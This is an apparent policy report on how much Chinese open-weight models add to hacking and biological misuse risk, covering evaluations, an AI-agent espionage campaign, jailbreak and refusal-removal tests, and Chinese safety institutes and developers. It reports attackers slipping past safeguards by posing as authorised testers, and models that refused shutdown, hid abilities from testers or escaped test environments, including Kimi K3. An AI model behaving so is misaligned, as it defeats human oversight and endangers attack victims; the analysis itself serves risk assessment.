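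Open models have become much better at hacking since 2025. That summer, Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 264 hacking challenges to see how dangerous an expert attacker could make it. The extra training hardly helped, and the model stayed below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model in the comparison. In five simulated networks, neither the altered model nor o3 completed an attack without hints from the researchers. A year later, an open model completed the 32-step attack in The Last Ones without hints, though the results are not directly comparable because the networks differed.

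Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts their model would need to make up for its lack of skill. It would have needed about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this might be practical for someone searching source code in private, but too easy to detect on a live network.

Price also affects misuse risk. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts won't help with a step the model can't perform, but for tasks it performs only occasionally, a low price could add more risk than a few months of progress.

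### What the models refuse

Evaluators also tested whether Chinese models would help an attacker who had not removed their refusals. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with 30 plainly malicious hacking tasks, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which had no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3 also attempted everything the two institutes asked of it. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and UK AISI asked again when it did.

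SaferAI reported no refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web. The wording of the tasks could explain much of the apparent conflict with CAISI's result. Many hacking tasks look like legitimate security work unless the user states a criminal purpose, which a competent attacker will not do. SaferAI also has a stake in the result, since Papadatos opposes such releases. CAISI's exploit tests and the joint test of K3 are nevertheless broadly consistent with SaferAI's result on hacking.

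CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers but did not test a version without refusals, so it describes its figures as a lower limit on misuse.

Keeping a model closed does not keep attackers out, because the same trick with wording can work on closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, describes four groups that attacked organisations between May and August 2026. They worked in Chinese, in Spanish and English, in Indonesian and in Russian. One compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming to be running authorised security tests.

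### The attacks in 14 countries

The largest known case of misuse involving a Chinese open-weight model became public on 29 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign by a group that the American security company links to China. Starting on 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

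The group used ARTEX, a harness, which is software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. In this campaign, ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the harness gives the model a command line, a shared record of what it has discovered, and a planner that splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. When one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

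Published counts of the victims differ widely. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders got in and stayed active, for example by installing a backdoor. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports about 140 compromised organisations. That figure is an estimate because it includes intrusions for which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence, so nine is the safe minimum.

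AI almost certainly made the group faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The number of commands is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that keeps failing also enters many. But the group's list of targets also grew in this campaign, the first in which CrowdStrike had seen it use AI. Meyers said that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

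The marginal risk depends on what the same group would have done without DeepSeek's weights. The group had alternatives, since it was already using a second model and ARTEX, judging by its documentation, also appears to work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who relied mainly on DeepSeek to direct the attack phase of a campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* adds that this attacker also used Western models. Attackers who mix models could probably replace any one of them, though perhaps at a higher price and with more refusals.

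Some of the intrusions also depended on help that did not come from a model. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 mail server export containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. Changing the keys would have blocked that route, whichever model the attackers used.

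It is also unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid for a hosted service. CrowdStrike calls the unidentified system "another commercial LLM", which might suggest that the group bought access to DeepSeek as well. If it bought that access from DeepSeek itself, the company could have monitored the requests and closed the accounts, and publishing the weights would have made no direct difference. If the group used its own copy or another firm's servers, DeepSeek could not have monitored the requests or cut off access. The campaign is strong evidence that AI agents help attackers, but much weaker evidence that open weights help them.

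How much misuse risk the model added depends partly on the attackers' skill, which is disputed. Kapko describes Vapor Panda as state-backed, whereas Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. If Nambiar is right, ARTEX and a capable model together added more than they would have for a skilled team, because they allowed amateurs to threaten foreign ministries. Nambiar also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. On loss of control, the campaign shows that a DeepSeek model can drive long chains of actions, though people still set its goals.

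A few days later, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign in which the roles of humans and AI were clearer. According to Help Net Security, Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand. After about a day of reconnaissance and a two-week pause, they installed an AI-directed agent, which helped them take over the main administrator accounts within three to four days. The model did much of the work after humans had broken in, the same division of labour as in The Last Ones, where the test begins after the attacker has entered the network.

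Wider trends are hard to interpret. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended, but some of the increase may come from better detection. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, say that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began to use AI, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups might have expanded for other reasons. Both firms sell protection against such attacks, and CrowdStrike advised potential victims to watch their devices and user accounts more closely, a service it offers.

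ARTEX itself is a small example of an irreversible release. iTnews reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse. Copies still circulate, and a commercial edition is on sale.

### Biology

None of these attacks involved biology, where the tests measure something further from actual harm. The most thorough worst-case study is still Wallace and colleagues' from August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model like it from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to use a web browser and answer biology questions, including exercises in which another model had planted errors in laboratory instructions.

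The altered model became very good at answering written questions about biological threats but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

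The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open models. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 at spotting errors in procedures. On long written answers about threats, its differences from those two models and Alibaba's Qwen3 were small enough to be noise. It was clearly ahead on a new set of laboratory problems that experts wrote from their own unpublished work. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it beat R1-0528 with a web browser by about three to five points.

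The comparison was uneven because OpenAI's researchers gave extra training only to their own model. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese ones. OpenAI also wanted to publish gpt-oss, so it had a reason to prefer a low estimate of that model's risk. The Chinese models already available made the American one look less risky, which shows how one country's releases affect another's. Small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, so Wallace and colleagues ask developers to consider absolute risk as well.

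The study can't establish the marginal risk of the 2026 models, which are far more capable in general. For those models, CAISI tested willingness to answer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a detailed procedure would count as a safeguard failure even if it didn't work.

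Evidence on ability comes mostly from unnamed frontier models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now outperform people with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory procedures and on solving problems in the laboratory. It also estimates, from data on general ability, that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. Open models may therefore have reached expert level in biology, or may soon, but their lag in biology could differ from their general lag.

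Few people want to make a biological weapon, and most of those who try would probably fail in the laboratory even with good written advice. But one success could kill far more people than any of the intrusions above, so a very small increase in its probability could account for most of the expected harm. Test scores cannot show an increase that small. A trial could at least narrow the uncertainty by having untrained people do harmless laboratory work, some with a current open model and others with only a search engine and the hosted models already on sale.

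## Whether Chinese institutes changed their research and testing

British and American organisations ran most of the tests that show how much Chinese open models could help an attacker. Chinese institutes are better placed to act on such results, because they write standards for Chinese companies, advise ministries and sometimes publish frameworks with developers. A Chinese company might also ignore a warning from the US Department of Commerce that it would take seriously from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

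### What would count as a change

Chinese work on AI safety has grown since R1, but growth alone is weak evidence that the institutes have adapted to open release. The institutes would have good reason to test more models for hacking skills even if every Chinese company kept its models closed.

Four kinds of change would be more convincing. An institute might study questions that arise only once weights are public, such as how much training it takes to undo a model's refusals or how to trace a modified copy to its source. It might set lower limits for open models than for hosted ones, as Concordia AI and Z.ai recommended in their November 2026 framework. It might test models without the safeguards a hosted service adds. It might also move staff or money to this work.

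Some tests without a service's safeguards are more demanding than others. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but left its trained-in refusals in place, while OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing.

Dates matter too. R1 can't explain work that was already under way in 2024, and work that began later may have had other causes.

### TC260's three frameworks

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, four months before R1. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee wanted to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and research institutes. It issued new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. Each lists risks and matches them with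 countermeasures.

The frameworks don't bind companies, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration, which guides TC260, to keep its influence without issuing new binding law.

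Version 1.0 already covered frontier risks, as Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time, but coverage of open weights came later. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, and they attribute this attention to the rapid spread of Chinese open models.

In version 2.0, TC260 named two dangers: defects in an open base model can pass into everything built on it, and criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open and foundation models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, because it addresses only the first danger. A company that builds on Qwen may inherit a flaw without knowing it, and could learn of the flaw from an assessment. But a criminal who retrains Qwen to write attack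 code hasn't inherited a flaw, so an assessment of inherited flaws would not detect the misuse.

Version 2.0 went further than its predecessor on weapons. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asked developers to exclude sensitive material in these fields from their training data. *Deep Ignorance* showed in experiments that this safeguard lasts longest in open weights. But TC260 proposed it as a response to weapons knowledge in general, so a developer who followed only the advice on open models would have missed it.

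Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a regulator assigns the level based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These factors don't include whether the weights are public. Scale of use could cover this only indirectly, and nobody can count the users of a downloaded model. TC260 names the same three factors in the principles of version 3.0.

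TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states the problem much more clearly. In a paragraph on unreliable safety mechanisms, it compares closed and open models. The maker of a closed model sets the safety rules centrally, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. An official Chinese document thus includes, in these two points about open models, two of the main premises of the case for withholding weights. The framework also lists direct tampering with a model's weights as a method of attack.

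This is a real advance on version 2.0, which mostly addressed flaws that spread by accident. But the passage treats the drawbacks of openness and closure as comparable, so a developer could reasonably conclude that either choice is acceptable. The drafters also classify foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk in their own right. On that view, a Chinese model that nobody can withdraw makes China safer, which is the strategic argument for open release.

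The section on hacking can also support release. TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security in cyberspace. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. An official who fears closed American models may well see strong open Chinese ones as part of the defence.

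The Cyberspace Administration drew attention to the risks of combining AI with biology shortly before version 3.0 appeared, according to a September headline in AI Safety in China. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, finds that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds others, such as threats to official ideology.

The revision, however, focused more on agents than on open models. OhmyNews relays a comparison of the three versions by Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. He says version 1.0 dealt with risks inside AI systems and in their use, version 2.0 added wider effects such as those on employment and ethics, and version 3.0 turned to agents and robots. Version 3.0 has an appendix of about nine pages on agents. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)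 also mentions agents in its headline.

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, as saying a few days after the release that China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. He was acknowledging a gap in testing even though his centre had helped to draft the framework. The danger he associated with open source was to its users. A backdoor in an imported component, for instance, threatens a Chinese bank that uses it. This differs from the danger of a Chinese model without its refusals, which threatens whomever the attacker chooses.

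In March 2026, TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety. Previously, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing had covered AI safety. The new group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of his deputies, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou asked the group at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for the year, published in April, were the grading of AI applications, the maturity of companies' security, humanlike services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on guardrails or grading could help with open models, but none of the six priorities is specifically about them. TC260 has also drafted rules on releasing models.

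### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and risk study

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models itself, so it could adapt more directly than a standards committee. In July 2025 it published version 1.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and applied the method to 18 models available by 10 July. Thirteen had open weights, including six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab included both kinds to compare the risks of different ways of developing and deploying a model.

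The researchers first measured general ability with 12 benchmarks in subjects such as programming and mathematics. They then looked for danger in seven areas:

- **Hacking:** the models tried to get into servers and find a hidden piece of text, and to turn a software flaw into a working attack.
- **Biology and chemistry:** they looked for errors in laboratory procedures and answered questions on hazardous subjects, and the researchers also recorded refusals.
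- **Persuasion:** they tried to change the opinions of people or of other models in conversation.
- **Deception:** the researchers checked whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, or deliberately do badly in a test to hide what it could do.
- **Uncontrolled AI research:** they checked whether a model would appear to follow its assigned goal during AI development while secretly pursuing another.
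- **Self-replication:** an agent tried to install a working copy of itself on another machine.
- **Collusion:** several agents tried to commit fraud together.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, although some reasoning models had reached yellow. For persuasion, most were in the yellow zone. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in yellow, and they wanted a more detailed analysis of possible attackers before saying more. They did not assign a zone for collusion because they thought that risk depended on more than the abilities of one model. They also found that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse in newer models.

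The 18 listed models are all ordinary releases, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-instruct, and none has had its refusals removed. The zones therefore describe the models as their developers supplied them. This is a smaller problem for tests such as breaking into a server, because a model that makes a full attempt and fails will not become more skilful when its refusals are removed, though further training might improve it. It is a bigger problem when a model can explain how to make a toxin but declines, since the refusal may be all that prevents an attacker from getting the answer.

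The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, did little better on this point, since they also reported mainly on models whose refusals were intact. A company produced the most thorough study of altered weights. Chinese and British testers also share some tools, as Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI publishes.

The study also shows why a single set of zones is a poor fit for open models. Most of the models tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for "controlled deployment", but the developers of the 13 open models had already published the weights.

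Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. Four months later, Concordia AI and Z.ai still thought their separate companion on open weights was necessary, so the revision apparently had not fully adapted the framework to open release.

A separate document can usefully go into detail that developers of hosted models don't need. But a developer who consults only the general framework may plan for controls that no longer apply once the weights are released. The laboratory has contributed much of the method that an open-weight test would need, but others produced the most explicit adaptation of it to open release.

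### What Concordia AI's scores measure

Concordia AI has the strongest claim to have changed its work, though some of the evidence predates R1. It published its report on responsible open-sourcing in April 2024. In early 2026 it helped run a workshop in Paris on managing the risks of open weights, together with Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, and in November it published the companion framework. In spring 2026 it was also about to hire seven people for research, events, safety testing and other work, according to its own newsletter, AI Safety in China. The newsletter gives no figure for how many of them would work on open models.

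Its largest testing project is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index on record had risen within a year in all four areas the platform covers: by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

Open and closed models generally had similar scores for ability and safety, although the very best models were mostly closed. The exception was biology, where open models scored notably lower and many models of both kinds had weak safeguards. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Concordia AI also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

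The same two families had consistently low risk indices, although they were among the most capable models. Good refusals evidently improve a model's rating a great deal, which is sensible for hosted models but misleading for open ones. Suppose two models have the same knowledge of dangerous biology, but one refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other refuses 40%. If both are hosted, the second is clearly riskier. If both can be downloaded, an attacker can remove the refusals from either, and the resulting models will be about equally dangerous. The better refusals still protect honest users from accidents and stop people who can't or won't alter a model.

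For this reason, the improvement in misuse safeguards that Concordia AI reported in May 2026 is less reassuring for open models than it sounds. The results would be more informative if Concordia AI also published each open model's score after a standard amount of harmful training. The difference between the two scores would be the "safety gap" that developers are asked to estimate under the companion framework.

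In July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform. AI Safety in China summarised the results in August with the headline that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new indices appeared with the new version, so a change of method may account for part of the rise. The upward direction matches the British and American tests, in which open models became much better at hacking between 2025 and 2026.

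Concordia AI advises developers to judge an open model by what it could do after an attacker modifies it, but its own published ratings depend heavily on how unmodified models behave.

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT is closer to the government than Concordia AI, and its tests influence companies more. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024, also before R1. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0, which added tests for frontier safety, meaning self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The new version also tests agents and covers sectors such as energy and finance.

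The published tests have been narrower than the plans. In 2025, according to AI Safety in China, CAICT released results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in version 2.0, and it had not said when it would examine the rest.

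The coding tests are the most relevant to open release. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found that most of the models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The finding is a useful warning for companies that build coding tools on such models, but as evidence about attackers it has the same weakness as Concordia AI's ratings.

CAICT has also tended to publish its results without naming the models, which may make developers more willing to take part. But a customer who reads that most coding models are poorly protected can't tell which ones to avoid, and outside researchers can't repeat the test on the same weights.

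In late 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Within months it had added loss of control to its benchmark. TC260 had already made preventing loss of control one of its principles in version 2.0, in September 2025, and kept it in version 3.0. Open release doesn't seem to explain this attention. TC260's examples in version 3.0 are models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test to attack real systems. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had not published those agents' weights.

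Chinese safety tests have also served to enforce content controls from the start. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. An institute that works for these regulators has to check first whether a model produces forbidden text. Such tests measure how well the released model complies with content rules, so they give evaluators little practice in testing what it could do after someone modifies it.

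### CnAISDA's members and the Singapore priorities

CnAISDA did not test models when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, so its members' publications are better evidence of its agenda. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory produced much of this evidence. Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, which is also a member, said in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from "low" to "medium". He also warned about deception by models and unpredictable chains of failures among agents. These frontier risks would deserve study whether or not companies published weights.

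Members have been more specific about open weights when working with foreign colleagues. In May 2026, an exchange in Singapore with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Its steering committee included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both prominent in CnAISDA, as well as Zhou Bowen, Zhang Yaqin and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance also contributed.

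The participants named the safety of open-weight models as one of the areas that had become critical in the past year. They set out five priorities for it:

- test what a model can do after deliberate retraining for harm, before anyone publishes it;
- filter dangerous material out of the training data;
- find ways to make a finished model forget dangerous skills so that it can't easily relearn them;
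- develop tools that trace harmful copies to their origin;
- prepare society for misuse, since prevention will sometimes fail.

The first four are the kind of research questions that would show a changed agenda. The participants also acknowledged that testing models after malicious retraining was still uncommon. They described open-weight safety as an area of mutual interest where competing countries can cooperate, because misuse crosses borders.

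A shared list is still a modest commitment. Any of the more than 100 contributors may have supported most of the document and paid little attention to one part, and institutes don't have to fund what their staff endorsed. Few people were behind the open-weight priorities, too. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and Stephen Casper were two of the three lead writers in Singapore. Galeev later helped write the companion framework, and Casper commented on it. The priorities are therefore good evidence that Chinese experts accept the problem, but weaker evidence that several Chinese institutes separately decided to work on it.

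### How quickly the same bodies reacted to agents

The response to OpenClaw shows how fast these organisations can change direction. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf, spread rapidly through China in early 2026. On 5 February a vulnerability database under the industry ministry carried a warning about security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guide.

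Standards and research followed almost immediately. TC260 released a draft guide to using the program, from installation to removal. The industry alliance that CAICT helps lead tested the security of cloud providers. Researchers from Tsinghua and Ant Group published a security framework, and CAICT and two universities found a flaw and supplied a fix. In May, according to Outlook India, three government bodies issued a policy that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and required developers to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse expects to be the world's first.

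The response to open weights looks slow compared with the response to OpenClaw, which prompted warnings, tests, a repair and draft standards within a few months. R1 appeared in January 2025. TC260 listed the risks of open-weight models eight months later, and took another year to describe clearly how people can remove the models' safeguards.

The difference is partly practical. A badly configured agent can leak the files of the Chinese official or company that installed it, and the victim knows whom to complain to. The victims of an altered open model may live abroad and may never find out which model the attacker used. Writing instructions for installing a program safely is also easier than inventing a safeguard that survives retraining, which no one has managed to do. Politics probably matters too. No ministry benefits from insecure agents, but open models are a national success that Xi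 has praised, so an institute that reports to a ministry may hesitate to study how dangerous those models could become.

### Which explanation fits best

The strongest evidence of a real adjustment is in what Chinese institutes write. Within two years, TC260 went from a framework with no authoritative discussion of open weights to one that describes removable safeguards and copies that nobody can repair. Chinese experts agreed in Singapore that evaluators should test models before release by retraining them for harmful uses. Concordia AI persuaded a major developer to endorse lower thresholds for open weights. These changes are hard to explain as a continuation of older plans, because in 2024 the most popular open models were American and Chinese institutes had less reason to worry about what Chinese companies released.

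The general growth in frontier testing is better explained as a continuation of earlier work. TC260's framework and CAICT's benchmark both existed in 2024, and Chinese researchers were studying chemical and biological misuse and power-seeking by AI systems before May of that year. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) stresses that version 3.0 keeps the underlying logic of the first two. More capable models, whether open or closed, would probably have pushed the institutes towards tests for hacking and deception even without R1, so those tests should not be attributed to concern about open release.

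A more critical interpretation is that Chinese institutes study problems with open models without asking whether developers should publish them. This interpretation fits the state bodies best. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed looking for inherited flaws as a countermeasure, and the official who spoke about version 3.0 worried about backdoors in components. Webster infers that officials did not consider open distribution an unacceptable risk, since DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all distributed openly. An institute working within this policy can improve open models a great deal while treating their release as settled.

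The interpretation is less convincing for Chinese experts as a whole. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, addressed the question of release directly in a paper that AI Safety in China summarised in spring 2026. They argued that open models did not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in ability could change this quickly. They proposed classifying models by their capabilities and how far they can spread, with the top category for highly capable models that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands.

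Liao and Zhang also wrote that China had no adequate way to assess the risks of open models, track where they spread or check foreign ones for backdoors. They proposed a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, in which companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods. There would be little need for such a centre if existing institutes had already reorganised their work around open release.

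Different explanations therefore fit different organizations. Concordia AI has adjusted its research agenda, building on a concern it had before R1. TC260 has changed how it describes the problem, but the grading factors in its principles still do not include whether a model's weights are public. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT have widened their tests of frontier risk, mostly in ways that would suit closed models equally well.

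The clearest gap is the lack of tests on deliberately altered weights in the main results that Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI have announced. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason, because the laboratory trains its own models, and retraining a published model to comply with harmful requests takes far less computing power than building one. The laboratory could take a current Chinese open model, remove its refusals, give it extra training in hacking or biology, and repeat its 2025 tests. If the altered model landed in a worse zone than the original, TC260's working group, which the laboratory's director chairs, would have test evidence for setting a stricter limit for open weights.

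## What Chinese developers now do before releasing weights

The main Chinese testing institutes don't publish results for deliberately altered weights, so the companies that train the models must do most of the checking before release. In early 2025 these companies published almost nothing about dangerous abilities. By the end of 2026 some were hiring outside testers, delaying the release of weights or weakening a model's hacking skills, and DeepSeek had set out conditions under which it would not publish a model at all.

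### Early promises and R1

In December 2024, a month before R1's release, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT helps lead. The following month, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) noted that Chinese companies were already producing models at the frontier, especially open ones, and that concern about risk had grown along with their abilities.

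The signatories promised measures such as safety testing, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept that promise if it does not publish the results. DeepSeek did not publish safety results for R1 until September 2025, in a Nature paper, eight months after releasing the weights. The paper reported results for R1 without DeepSeek's external risk controls, which downloaded copies do not include. Someone deciding in January whether to build a product on R1 would have needed those results.

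In the same month, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for such risks. The newspaper added that American companies publish findings of this kind and Chinese companies do not. The report about DeepSeek relies on one anonymous source, but it suggests that the weak point at the time may have been more in disclosure than in testing.

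DeepSeek has also published a document that explains in general terms how its models work and how it trains them, and describes this as part of a user's right to know. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, quotes DeepSeek's privacy policy on location and payment data. This information is useful to customers of the hosted chatbot, but it doesn't help anyone judge what an attacker could do with the weights.

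### The GLM models and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI appeared five months later. Z.ai may have tested the model carefully, but it had not told the public what test result would have stopped the release. Outsiders learned about the model's hacking capabilities mainly from British and American tests.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the full weights on 27 July. The company promoted it chiefly for its capabilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though the company acknowledged that K3 trailed the best American models overall. The Wire China reports that K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web interface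 programming within a day of the announcement.

K3 was therefore in use before the weights were public, which amounts to a short staged release whether or not Moonshot intended it as a safety measure. The British and American institutes used part of this time for their joint hacking tests. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that K3 also broke out of a UK AISI testing environment. It did not then attack other companies' websites, as some American models had done, but researchers took the escape as a sign that it lacked cybersecurity controls. Eleven days would have been very little time to correct such a fault, and Moonshot ultimately withheld nothing from the release.

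Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. According to Ding and Anderson, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Such warnings help even if the model's safeguards later fail, because once an organisation has fixed a flaw, no model can exploit it. But Z.ai could only warn the organisations it could reach about the flaws it had found.

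Reports disagree on when the GLM-5.3 weights became available, with Ding and Anderson giving August. The date affects how much credit Z.ai deserves for outside review, because Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* says that Concordia AI worked with Z.ai in September to check the risks of its open-weight models. If the weights were public in August, any findings from September came too late to change that release, though they could have influenced the next one.

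### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson write that recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba combine weaker offensive skills with better defensive ones. Tencent also had two outside companies, the Israeli-American start-up Alice and Beijing-based Fangcun AI, review Hy4's risks.

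Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, explained the concern at an event in Hong Kong that month. He expects the hacking abilities of AI models, and soon their biological ones, to reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

How long these reductions last depends on whether the companies filtered the training data, removed knowledge from the finished model, or only trained it to refuse. All three methods might produce the same low score on a hacking test, but retraining would undo some more easily than others. Ding and Anderson don't report which method either company used.

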